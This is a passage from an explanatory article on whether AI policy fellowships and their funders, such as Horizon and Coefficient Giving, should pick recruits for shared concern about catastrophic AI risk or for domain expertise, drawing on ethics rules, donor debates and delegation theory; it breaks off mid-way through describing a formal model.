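# Choosing AI policy recruits for their views on catastrophic risk or for their expertise

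## What does it mean to select AI policy recruits for their views or for their expertise?

AI policy is the work of deciding what governments should do about artificial intelligence, including which systems to regulate, test or buy. It requires people who understand the technology, and legislatures in particular have few of them. The US Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1974. House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995 (Moran, 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*), and six of the largest technology companies now together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Private organisations try to address the shortage of expertise by running courses and fellowships that prepare people for AI policy jobs, and some pay the recruit's salary for the first year or two.

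Several of the largest funders behind this work worry most about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. When choosing whom to back, these funders can prefer people who already believe this risk is serious, or they can prefer credible policy experts regardless of their views on it.

Here, a sponsor is the programme or funder that selects, trains or pays a recruit, and a host is the congressional office, agency or think tank where the recruit works.

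### From a first course to a permanent job

People often learn about AI safety before they come across any job in it. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a course from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people in AI safety. The course convinced her that the work was urgent. A grant then let her leave her job and paid for a master's degree in machine learning in London. After a research internship at Berkeley, she joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* includes her story among those of past recipients. Her post is technical, and the funder picked her story as a success, so it is evidence that the route exists but not of how many people complete it.

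Philanthropy pays for much of this first stage. Coefficient Giving, the funder behind Souly's grant, also pays for courses, bootcamps, retreats and regular meetups run by others, under a funding call reproduced in UC Santa Cruz's *Capacity building to address risks from transformative AI*. Where a programme advertises can lead to some selection on views before anyone fills in a form. The Horizon Fellowship, a Washington programme for specialists in AI and biotechnology, has appeared on an effective altruism opportunities board as *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and careers staff at Rutgers have circulated it to their students. Regular readers of the board have probably met the arguments about catastrophe already, while a public-affairs student who sees the Rutgers notice may never have thought about them.

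Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives Horizon's timetable for 2027, which is a fair example of the later stages. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Successful applicants then get about ten weeks of remote, part-time training in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, during which they can keep an existing job and its pay. Other sponsors concentrate on the training stage. For example, the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, run by the research organisation GovAI, takes both newcomers and experienced people from neighbouring fields.

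Fellows then choose which hosts to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and the host decides whether to make an offer. Nearly all fellows find a place. Horizon pays the full salary from the first day of the placement: $78,000 a year for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows, and $190,000 or more for senior fellows, with a further $17,000 in place of benefits. The host supervises and directs all of the work.

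Placements last six or twelve months, and some fellows get a second term. After that, an ordinary employer takes over the funding from the sponsor, which in a government post means the taxpayer pays. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government. Moving from a placement to a permanent government job can be legally awkward. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office, describes one route by which outsiders enter federal agencies. An agency may pay all, some or none of the cost of an assignment lasting up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. But OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent appointments to the people they borrow this way, or to use the scheme to help anyone change career, so anyone who wants to stay has to find another route.

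### The movement and the funder behind many programmes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. It traces back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many followers later came to prioritize catastrophic AI risk, and a good number took jobs at the leading AI companies. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70% of members leaned left and the average age was 32. A sponsor that recruited only from EA would therefore draw on a young, mostly left-leaning group. The survey figures also help explain why the movement is easy for the Trump administration to attack, as its officials were doing by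 name in September 2026.

Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Much of its work is unrelated to AI, such as its support for malaria vaccine trials, farm animal campaigns and the movement to build more housing. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its support for AI safety to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. Those totals include technical research, security and field-building, so training policy staff can account for only part of them. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) roughly estimates that Coefficient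 gave over six times as much in 2025 as the next largest AI safety funder.

Some of the same fortune also funds the fellowships. Horizon received $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the largest share, $11.8 million. Coefficient helps to direct the foundation's giving, so a fellow's pay can come from a programme whose funder Coefficient advises.

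Coefficient Giving describes its relationship with EA in slightly different but compatible ways to different audiences. When the organization changed its name, staff told readers of EA's online forum that the relationship had not changed and that funding for EA community groups would continue. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the EA label had "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff came from outside EA. Berger also expects that the technical experts philanthropy supports today "could then get hired by the regulators down the line".

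### Two separate traits

A recruit has a shared risk view if he or she already believes that catastrophic AI risk is serious and should be a policy priority. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so a sponsor that asked only whether the danger was real would turn away only a minority. A trade lawyer could believe the danger is real and still think that Congress should give priority to tariffs. The recruit must also hold the view before being selected. Souly became convinced on a course, and a sponsor that teaches people about the risk is doing something different from one that admits only those who already believe in it.

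Domain expertise is proven knowledge of a field that policy needs, such as law, security, procurement, legislation or machine learning. Other people can usually check it by looking at what the person has drafted, built, published or run.

A recruit's views on catastrophic risk are separate from their expertise, as four hypothetical recruits illustrate. Public debate tends to conflate the two, as if everyone worried about the risk were an amateur and every expert were a sceptic.

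| | Shares the risk view | Does not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Has domain expertise | Ruth has spent twelve years as a Pentagon procurement lawyer. She thinks loss of control over AI is the gravest problem her field will meet. | Helen is an export-control specialist who has traced smuggled chips through four countries. She regards talk of extinction as speculation. |
| Lacks domain expertise | Tom has a philosophy degree and led a student reading group on AI catastrophe. He has never read an appropriations bill. | Ben has an economics degree and likes technology. He has no settled opinion about its dangers. |

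Any sponsor in this field would choose Ruth over Ben, however it weighed the two traits. The weighting begins to matter when Ruth has accepted another job and the last place must go to Tom or Helen. Candidates like Ruth, who have both traits, are scarce, so people disagree about which trait should count for more.

The table doesn't show that expertise and worry both come in degrees and can influence each other. A machine-learning researcher may have become worried because of what she knows, and Helen might think differently after a year of reading test results from new models. Tom can learn how a bill becomes law, but how fast he can learn it and whether the office can wait depend on the post.

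### Why a government post is different

A campaign group that wants stricter AI laws can openly hire people for their views, because it pays and directs its staff and anyone who deals with them knows what they want. The case is less straightforward for a fellow in a Senate office or a federal agency, because the sponsor pays the fellow, the host directs the work, and the two may have different aims. Think tank fellows are an intermediate case, because they also have a separate sponsor but do not act for the state.

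Once a placement starts, the sponsor has little formal say. Horizon's head told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in an interview (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*) that the fellow and the host settle what the fellow works on. A sponsor that keeps to such terms has most of its influence when it chooses whom to train and put forward. This is a large part of why the choice between Tom and Helen provokes such strong feeling. The host has a choice too, and can decline them both.

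Congress has long worried about privately paid staff. In 1977 a House commission concluded that private corporations and other outsiders should not pay for the House's official business, and the House banned private supplements to office budgets. The ban also covers free labour, but fellowships are an exception. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a fellowship programme must chiefly benefit the fellow's education and must not give "undue advantage to special interest groups". An office may not assign a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist whose drug company continues to pay her may work for the Science Committee for a year if she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Ethics Committee justified such limits by warning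 that a person who offers a member free help "may have his or her own agenda".

These rules fit a drug company better than a philanthropy. The company stands to gain money from a bill. A foundation that fears catastrophe gains no money from a law on AI testing, though it may have spent a great deal in the hope of one. It is not obvious whether such a law would count as an indirect benefit to the sponsor, and the committee's fellowship examples, which deal with colleges, the drug company and a foreign visitor, do not settle the question. The House Ethics Committee's 1990 policy letter also leaves "special interests" undefined.

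Executive agencies have a broader standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Basic obligation of public service* (2014) begins with the principle that "Public service is a public trust". Employees must act impartially and give no private organisation preferential treatment, according to the current regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Cusick (2006), then head of the federal ethics office, reminded agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that the whole code of conduct covers outsiders on detail under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. OPM also applies the criminal conflict-of-interest statute to them, but that statute is narrower and concerns matters in which the person or a connected organisation has a financial stake.

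Officials can still properly hold beliefs about AI. Every official arrives with opinions, and the duty of impartial service governs what the official does with them. If a senator asks whether a testing requirement would work, Ruth and Helen have the same duty to answer honestly, even if the answer would disappoint whoever pays them. Outsiders have trouble checking whether they do. In April 2016, POGO, a watchdog group, reviewed the public records on sponsored fellows and found that some senators had employed fellows without filing the required forms. The House had no disclosure records to examine.

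### What the two sides want

People who give more weight to whether recruits share their concern about catastrophic risk want officials who will raise the danger unprompted and keep working on it after news coverage fades. They fear that experts who think the risk is remote will use scarce posts to work on more familiar problems, and that governments will notice the mistake too late to correct it.

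People who put expertise first want recruits who can do the host's work well from the first month and whom colleagues in both parties will trust. They fear that if sponsors choose people because they share the sponsors' views, those advisers will reach the same answer whatever the question, and hosts will start to see every fellow, including Helen, as the funder's agent.

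## What do the main fellowships and funders select for?

The best-known AI policy fellowships publish their selection criteria, and none publicly requires applicants to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They ask for knowledge or ability, and differ mainly in how much interest in advanced AI they expect applicants to have already shown. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon Fellowship, deserves the closest look because it places people in government and because donors who fear catastrophe disagree about whether to fund it.

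### How Horizon began

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem that its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, faced in 2019 while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he had helped launch. Many candidates knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that hiring them was "really risky". It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted a programme that would help technologists move into policy work.

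Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, incubated the project and gave almost $3 million to support the 2022 class. All 15 finalists in the first year found a host. The funder described the purpose a little differently from Zwetsloot. Its call for the next round, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, invited people who were interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biosecurity or had relevant experience or knowledge, and named managing those impacts as one of Open Philanthropy's top priorities. It also pointed applicants to articles on AI policy and catastrophic biological risks from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism.

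Anyone who knew that literature would have recognised the concern behind the call. But applicants could qualify on expertise alone, so the wording did not exclude a sceptical specialist like Helen. Open Philanthropy asked for demonstrated expertise in three of its four fellowship categories and accepted "demonstrated interest" only from junior fellows at think tanks.

Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon took no policy positions, taught none to fellows, and would refuse money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. Outsiders have trouble checking that last promise. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to the filings on Grantable. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, which let donors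 recommend grants without being named in the public record.

### What Horizon asks for now

In the 2027 call that Binghamton University circulated, Horizon says competitive candidates generally have "demonstrated subject-matter expertise" in their area of technology. It accepts coursework, jobs, research projects, policy writing or deep self-study as evidence, and does not require policy experience. The fellowship has three tracks, for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. Horizon added a senior level this year. Senior fellows typically have at least twelve years' experience and may lead a team's work or advise senior officials.

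Nothing in the call concerns an applicant's view of catastrophic risk. The standard of expertise is also looser than it sounds. Tom, the philosophy graduate who ran a reading group, might count his reading as self-study and apply for a junior place, though he would go to a think tank rather than a Senate office. Ruth, with twelve years in Pentagon procurement, could apply at the senior level if she had also led people and could show knowledge of AI.

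Horizon does screen for one kind of motivation. Zwetsloot said that a programme meant to start public-service careers has "got to select for people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries", and that paying fellows too much would attract the wrong applicants. Fellows' base salary was $105,000 at the time and is now $130,000. Accepting a pay cut is evidence of commitment, but a person can do so for the sake of national security or medical research, or out of fear of losing control over AI.

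Horizon's newer AI Rapid Response Fellowship is an exception to the rule on pay. It is for experienced people who can start AI security work in an executive-branch office almost immediately, and it pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, with senior salaries starting at $250,000. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists the qualifications: relevant expertise and work experience, strong communication, US citizenship and preferably a security clearance. Helen's export-control work would fit this list well, but Tom would have little chance of being selected.

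Horizon placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and January 2026 and was then training another 35, its largest cohort, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). When the total was just over 50, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reported that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. Horizon's current figure is over 90%, but that includes jobs outside government, and Horizon does not break it down by what alumni work on.

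The advert also states that the core goal of the fellowship and of Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time programme of mentoring and grants, is to "maximize the number of career transitions into technology policy work". Tom and Helen would each add one to that number, and so would a former fellow who spent the next decade arguing against AI testing laws. A donor who wants to reduce catastrophic risk therefore needs information that the number does not provide.

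Horizon also recruits across party lines. In 2026 it ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Some past participants have joined the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and others have joined Horizon's own fellowship, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

### How other programmes compare

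GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, both run three-month fellowships and come closer than Horizon to asking what an applicant cares about. GovAI wants "a serious interest" in using one's career to help the world through the transition to advanced AI. It lists this under team fit, alongside openness to feedback and comfort with uncertainty. IAPS puts good judgement and an aptitude for understanding AI's implications first. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* adds that interest and fluency in the topics IAPS works on are "a key part of the selection process". IAPS's policy fields include chip export controls, AI-enabled cyberattacks and ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement.

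An economist who expects AI to change very little would struggle to show GovAI that serious interest, but someone who worries mainly about China or unemployment would not. The IAPS test favours people who have already read a good deal about frontier AI, many of whom will have come across the arguments about catastrophe. These criteria probably raise the share of fellows who hold the shared risk view, but neither organisation has published figures showing by how much. The criteria do not limit places to young enthusiasts. Yvette Bourcicot, an IAPS alumna, already had more than two decades of experience in national security and technology policy, most recently as a senior Army official.

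RAND, a research organisation, puts more weight on a record of research. Its *AI Policy Resident* requires applicants for the residency to have experience of research or analysis on AI, emerging technology or its governance, and a commitment to "quality and objectivity". A 2025 advert, *AI Policy Research Resident*, sought "mission-driven" people. An applicant could reasonably take the mission to be public service, national security or AI safety.

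TechCongress, which has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, recruits for technical skill. It asks applicants to its early-career fellowship for two to six years of experience (TechCongress, *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*). On motives, its first published lesson from eleven years of choosing fellows is that "sincerity matters" (Khan, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*).

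TechCongress expanded its AI work in 2024 with a fellowship for federal agencies. It looked for seven or more years of technical work or postgraduate study, and said that a wide range of views would improve policy. One stated aim in TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* was to address "the present risks and potential harms posed by AI", which leans towards harms already under way. Fellows also had to sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest. This covered unpaid activities and board seats, so volunteer campaigning could count as a conflict, as could owning shares.

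| Programme | Motivation | Views on catastrophic risk | Expertise | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, 2027 | Wants to apply expertise to hard problems in technology policy | No stated requirement | Knowledge of a technology, including from self-study | None needed in policy; years of work decide the level |
| GovAI DC Winter Fellowship, 2027 | Serious interest in a career helping with the transition to advanced AI | No stated requirement; seeks a range of perspectives | Any skill or knowledge useful to AI policy | None required; undergraduates may apply |
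| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship, 2027 | Interest in the institute's topics | No stated requirement, but expects fluency in those topics | Judgement and aptitude; technical expertise not expected | Policy experience helps |
| RAND AI policy residency | Commitment to quality and objectivity | No stated requirement | Analysis and communication | Research or analysis on AI or technology governance |
| TechCongress AI Security Fellowship, 2024 | Commitment to a diverse AI policy field; plans for using the fellowship | No stated requirement; welcomes a wide range of views | Advanced technical ability | Seven or more years |

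A sponsor can also select people for the subject they propose to work on, without asking for their views on catastrophic risk. The Federation of American Scientists invites applicants for its policy fellowship to propose a project on frontier AI safety, and its suggested themes include governing catastrophic risks from AI. It expects each fellow to identify a concrete problem and a feasible route to a law, standard or other policy. An applicant could propose a way to track advanced chips, which would fit the suggested theme of compute governance, without saying whether they think AI could cause human extinction.

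Some of these organisations have financial ties, which makes it harder to treat them as independent experiments. Horizon has given $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to the grants database Impala.

The categories a fellowship is listed under are poor evidence of how interviewers at Horizon or RAND choose between applicants, though outsiders often infer a programme's purpose from them. One effective altruism board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under AI safety, information security and biosecurity, and another listing put it under "Global catastrophic risks". *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists RAND's fellowship under AI safety and international security. These categories reflect why the boards think a programme is worth readers' time.

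### The donors' dispute over Horizon

Horizon has faced opposite accusations. In 2023 *The Chronicle* asked Zwetsloot whether Open Philanthropy's money biased fellows towards long-term AI risks and away from current harms. *Politico*'s reporting that year raised the same suspicion. About two years later, some people who share Open Philanthropy's fears about long-term risks complained that Horizon's fellows were not worried enough.

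Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, made the complaint in a short post, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, meaning that Horizon's people are not convinced that AI threatens human existence. Samin thought many in the AI safety world had failed to notice this. He later added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of Horizon people. His more serious charge was that some fellows actively work against efforts to reduce the risk. He argued that many people think good technology policy means rules that do not slow the companies' growth. If he is right, a donor who wants to reduce the risk could be funding people who will oppose that work.

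One participant replied that Horizon deliberately mixes people who fear catastrophe with people who want technology policy to go well in general, and that both aims are worthy. Another understood why donors might want a firmer test, saying that funders had been "burnt many times" by giving money to people who said they cared about safety, without asking whether those people thought AI might kill everyone and ranked that at or near the top of their priorities.

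Another defender pointed out that Horizon had never claimed to share the donors' view, and said it would be wrong for Horizon to act on such a view while pretending otherwise. The defender argued that donors should instead ask how closely Horizon's idea of expertise correlates with the results they want. The defender accepted that the correlation might be low or even negative, but doubted that an openly risk-focused institute could place fellows as successfully.

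That doubt is plausible, because hosts choose whom to accept and a congressional office may be wary of a fellowship with a declared cause. But nobody in the exchange offered a test of it. It also applies only to donors who are set on placing people in government, since someone who wants to reduce the risk can give to a campaign or a research group instead.

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, made that choice. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, his top candidates included PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warn openly about the danger. He listed Horizon under "Would not fund", together with CSET, the think tank where Zwetsloot had once recruited. According to another participant in the later dispute, Dickens found Horizon's work not very relevant to existential risk and thought it 55% likely that Horizon was net-negative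 for the world. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) reported that his broad priorities had hardly changed.

Dickens's 55% credence means he thinks Horizon is only slightly more likely to do harm than good. If it must do one or the other, and the possible good and harm are equally large, the expected effect is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, or a loss of one tenth of the full effect. But if the possible good is more than about 1.22 times the possible harm (0.55 ÷ 0.45), the expected effect is positive. A donor could therefore accept Dickens's probability and still give, if they think one well-placed expert in a crisis would do sufficiently more good than an unhelpful fellow would do harm. The donor would still have to compare Horizon with other uses of the money.

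The evidence about what fellows believe is even thinner. When asked for his basis, Samin said he had talked to many people, some of them fellows or Horizon staff and others people who talk to them. Another participant had spoken a couple of years earlier to one fellow who did not care about existential risk. Dickens shared Samin's impression but called his own evidence weak and Horizon "pretty opaque". He had written to Horizon and received no reply, and he conceded that his message made the answer he wanted obvious, so a yes would have proved little.

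Nobody in the dispute cited a survey of fellows. In *Thoughts on my donation process*, Dickens said that all his criticisms of organisations rested on public information, and Horizon's published figures cover placements and careers, not beliefs. Private conversations could mislead in either direction. A fellow who advises members of both parties has good reason not to discuss extinction with a campaigner, while one who hopes for a grant from a worried donor has reason to sound worried. A fellow can also take the danger seriously without making it a priority, and the conversations may not have separated the two.

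Fellows' work is easier to observe. The examples Zwetsloot gave in 2023 included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia, and one fellow had helped to run the government's free Covid test programme. These examples fit Samin's picture of a broad technology fellowship, but Zwetsloot, a founder, chose them for a newspaper, and they do not support Samin's claim that some fellows work against safety. For its favourable review, Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, all of whom planned to stay in public service, but it did not report what they thought of catastrophic risk.

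## What is the case for recruiting people who already share the concern?

The donors who criticise Horizon judge it partly by what its fellows believe, which makes sense only if those beliefs affect what fellows do in office and afterwards. There are several reasons to think they do. A sponsor cannot watch fellows at work, its own staff may come to want other things as it grows, fellows take their contacts into later jobs, and few people in government share the concern about catastrophic risk. Political scientists have studied a more general version of this problem by modelling how a legislature delegates to officials whose aims differ from its own.

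### Work the sponsor cannot check

A principal-agent problem arises when one party hands a task to another and cannot fully see how it is done. In teaching slides from *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik gives the examples of a manager and an employee, and of Congress and the bureaucracy, and notes that perfect monitoring is either infeasible or expensive.

Policy advice is especially hard to check. Suppose a senator has to give up one part of an AI bill to win votes, and a fellow recommends dropping the testing requirement. The fellowship's sponsor will probably never see the memo, and even if it did, it could not easily tell whether the fellow thought the requirement would be cut anyway or thought testing was a waste of money. The law's effects may take years to appear, and dozens of other people will have shaped it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) treat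 this as a basic feature of public agencies, which cannot write contracts that reward performance and so need personnel policies that attract and keep people who care about the work for its own sake.

A sponsor has even less control than an agency, because the host directs the fellow. Choosing someone who already shares the sponsor's goals is a substitute for supervision. On this argument, Tom, the philosophy graduate who fears catastrophe, would fight for the testing requirement even when unsupervised. Helen, the export-control specialist who thinks talk of extinction is speculation, might trade it for a stronger clause on chip smuggling. This argument is about recruits' goals, but field studies of public servants have tested a separate claim that believers also work harder.

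A sponsor may not know what it wants a fellow to do. Luke Muehlhauser described this problem in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), when he led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing "intermediate goals", nearer aims that would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. He found very little agreement among experienced colleagues on which goals would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk.

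Muehlhauser's account supports the monitoring argument in one way. He wrote that if the goals were clearer, his team could fund more people who pursued them effectively, whether or not those people were sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. A sponsor that cannot say exactly what it wants has to rely on recruits to recognise good opportunities, and they need to share its purpose to do that.

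But the same disagreement weakens the argument. People who have worried about AI for years disagree about whether to speed it up or slow it down, so two recruits who share the concern may support opposing policies. One might want a moratorium on large training runs, while the other wants careful American companies to stay ahead of careless foreign ones. The sponsor can infer little about which of these Tom would support from knowing that he is worried. The host can also do some of the checking, since it reads the memos and will notice bad ones.

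### How an organisation drifts

An organisation can move away from its founding purpose without anyone changing their mind. If ten people who all share the concern start a programme that doubles in size every year, and half of each year's new staff share the concern, then 75% of the staff share it after one year, 63% after two and 56% after three. Some of the newcomers who don't share it are then promoted and start hiring, and they have no particular reason to look for people who do. Muehlhauser described the same mechanism working in the other direction, noting that longtermists who built up their careers might reach roles with hiring authority, which would help them bring more longtermists into the field.

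A programme that aims to make a rare catastrophe less likely has no equivalent of a business's accounts to eventually show that it has drifted from its purpose, so its staff may fall back on what they can count. Horizon's goal of maximising career moves might look like this kind of drift to a worried donor, but Zwetsloot and his funder had described the fellowship's purpose differently from the start.

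The risk that a programme will drift from its purpose is a better reason to test the views of the people who run it than those of every fellow. The person who sets the admission criteria needs to understand and want the programme's purpose, while its accountant mainly needs to be good at accounts. A fellow like Helen cannot make a Senate office drift from the sponsor's purpose, because the office never had that purpose. A stricter rule would also exclude good staff, and people hired because they agree with the founders are badly placed to notice if the founders were wrong.

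### Power after the job ends

In 2025 three people left Epoch AI, an organisation that studies and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. Some people in effective altruism were dismayed. One said on the movement's online forum that Open Philanthropy had given Epoch $9 million, and that the new company would supply training data to help AI replace workers.

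Chris Leong, who started that discussion, used the case to answer people who ask why organisations don't just hire whoever can do the job best. He called it short-sighted to consider only what happens while the person works for you, because "hiring someone or offering them an opportunity empowers them". Researchers outside Epoch had shared information freely with its staff because they believed everyone was trying to make AI go well. Leong thought the departures would damage that trust and make it harder for Epoch to raise money from donors worried about extinction.

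When Mechanize later turned to automating software engineering, one of its founders defended the plan on the forum. He argued that faster AI progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harms large enough to outweigh them. Leong suspected that money could have distorted the founders' judgement, but said he had no way of knowing. If the founder's account is right, he acted on the kind of sincere belief that a test of risk views would probably detect.

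A fellow in government gains at least as much power as a researcher does. After a year in a Senate office, Helen would know which staff draft the AI bills, how they weigh evidence and whom they trust. She could later use that knowledge to help a company defeat a testing law. A sponsor that considers only the placement year would overlook this risk.

Other participants pointed out that Epoch's forecasts would repeat what it already believed if it screened recruits and hired only those who expected the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most tasks. One of Mechanize's founders expected AGI to take 30 to 40 years, and a participant had found it refreshing to hear that view from someone at Epoch. The same participant thought Epoch had to choose between tolerating employees who might start companies like Mechanize and biasing its forecasts.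 Another replied that Epoch could have avoided this choice by hiring people with varied forecasts who all disliked the idea of accelerating AI. A person can expect AGI to come late and still think it dangerous, or put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and still oppose speeding AI up.

Leong did not think shared beliefs were essential. He might want to empower someone "diligent, honest, wise and responsible" whose views were the opposite of his own in many ways, and thought agreement mattered when those qualities were missing. Another participant suggested that a strong attraction to money was a better warning sign than a person's philosophy. That fits the movement's record, since many of the effective altruists who joined leading AI companies presumably shared the concern when they did. Three departures from one organisation show that the loss can be large when recruits turn against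 a sponsor's aims, but not how often sceptics do this or whether believers do it less often.

### Too few people who share it

Muehlhauser wrote his 2021 account to explain why Open Philanthropy was struggling to spend its AI governance money as fast as it wanted. He named three bottlenecks. There were very few longtermists, and fewer still with relevant skills. Open Philanthropy did not know which intermediate goals to pursue. It also found it hard to design research projects on that question that non-longtermists could usefully do.

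He estimated that there were "a few thousand" longtermists worldwide. He based this on a survey in which 40% of effective altruists put the long-term future first and a separate estimate of about 6,500 active members of the movement, which together imply about 2,600 people. By comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. The estimate is a weaker guide to how many people feared AI, because someone can fear a catastrophe for the sake of people alive today without being a longtermist.

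Scarcity favours whichever trait an office lacks, so it can be a reason to prefer a candidate like Tom. If a committee already has three good lawyers and nobody who will ask what happens when an AI system escapes its developers' control, the first person to ask may be worth more than a fourth lawyer. But technical experts are scarce in Congress too, and Helen would add more to an office where no one understands chips.

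Open Philanthropy did not respond to the shortage by funding only people who agreed with it. As far as Muehlhauser knew, the "vast majority" of its AI governance grants supported people who were not sympathetic to longtermism, some of whom had perhaps never heard of it. He encouraged longtermists to spend years building credibility, "both deserved and perceived", so that they could help once it was clearer what to do. Readers interested in US policy could start with the Open Philanthropy fellowship that became Horizon. He was in effect advising people like the hypothetical recruit Tom to become more like Ruth, the worried procurement lawyer.

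Much of this has changed since 2021. The funder, now Coefficient Giving, has found far more AI safety work it is willing to pay for, and concern about AI has spread well beyond effective altruism.

These changes make worried recruits easier to find. Such people may still be rare in government, though, because a member of the public who fears AI may not want to work on it. If they are no longer rare, the scarcity argument is much weaker.

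### The ally principle

In political science, the ally principle holds that, all else equal, a superior should delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to the superior's own. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, call this an axiom of institutional design but argue that it fails in many historical cases.

The "all else equal" condition matters. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) examined which assumptions the standard models of delegation need. According to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, they found that the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed, but can fail when they are not or when they differ in ability.

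An example with invented numbers shows why ability matters. Place possible AI policies on a line, with the sponsor's preferred outcome at 0. Tom also wants 0, but he does not know how the rules will work in practice, so he misses by 3, half the time in each direction. Helen wants 2 and knows how to get it. The sponsor does better with Helen, whose decisions land closer to 0. If a year of training cut Tom's error to 1, the sponsor would do better with him. The ally principle settles the choice between two equally able recruits, such as Ruth and an equally experienced lawyer who dismisses the risk. To choose between Tom and Helen, the sponsor must first estimate how far Tom would miss because of his inexperience.

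A recruit who shares the concern can also be too sure of the answer. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) show that a superior can gain by choosing an agent who is less certain in advance about which action is best, when the agent must work to gather information. This is because a more confident agent tends to look for confirmation.

Jo adds a complication for any office with a hierarchy. In Jo's model, a subordinate makes the first decision and a boss must spend time and effort to change it, so the subordinate can get away with anything the boss would not bother to overrule. Suppose the legislature wants 0, an agency's career staff want 3, and the agency head will put up with any outcome within 1 of their own preference. If the head also wants 0, the staff will choose 1 and the head will let it stand. The legislature would do better with a head who wants −1, because the staff could then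 move the outcome only to 0. The best head for the legislature is someone who disagrees with it slightly, in the opposite direction from the staff.

The evidence from real legislatures is mixed. Researchers lack a good measure of what agencies want, so most test the principle indirectly, by asking whether Congress or a state legislature delegates more when the same party controls both the legislature and the executive. Jo reports that one study of major federal laws since the Second World War found the expected pattern, while a study of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 found no such link.

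### Why people who care become the experts

The ally principle takes each agent's ability as given. Gailmard and Patty (2007) ask in *Slackers and Zealots* where expert officials come from, and their answer is the best theoretical support for hiring people with strong convictions.

The model has a legislature and an official, who interact over two periods. In each period the official chooses a policy, x, and events add a random shock, ω, so the outcome is y = x + ω. The legislature wants y to be zero. Only an official who has become an expert, at a cost c, can foresee the shock. Before the official acts, the legislature sets a limit, D, and the official may choose any policy from −D to D, so a larger D gives the official more discretion.

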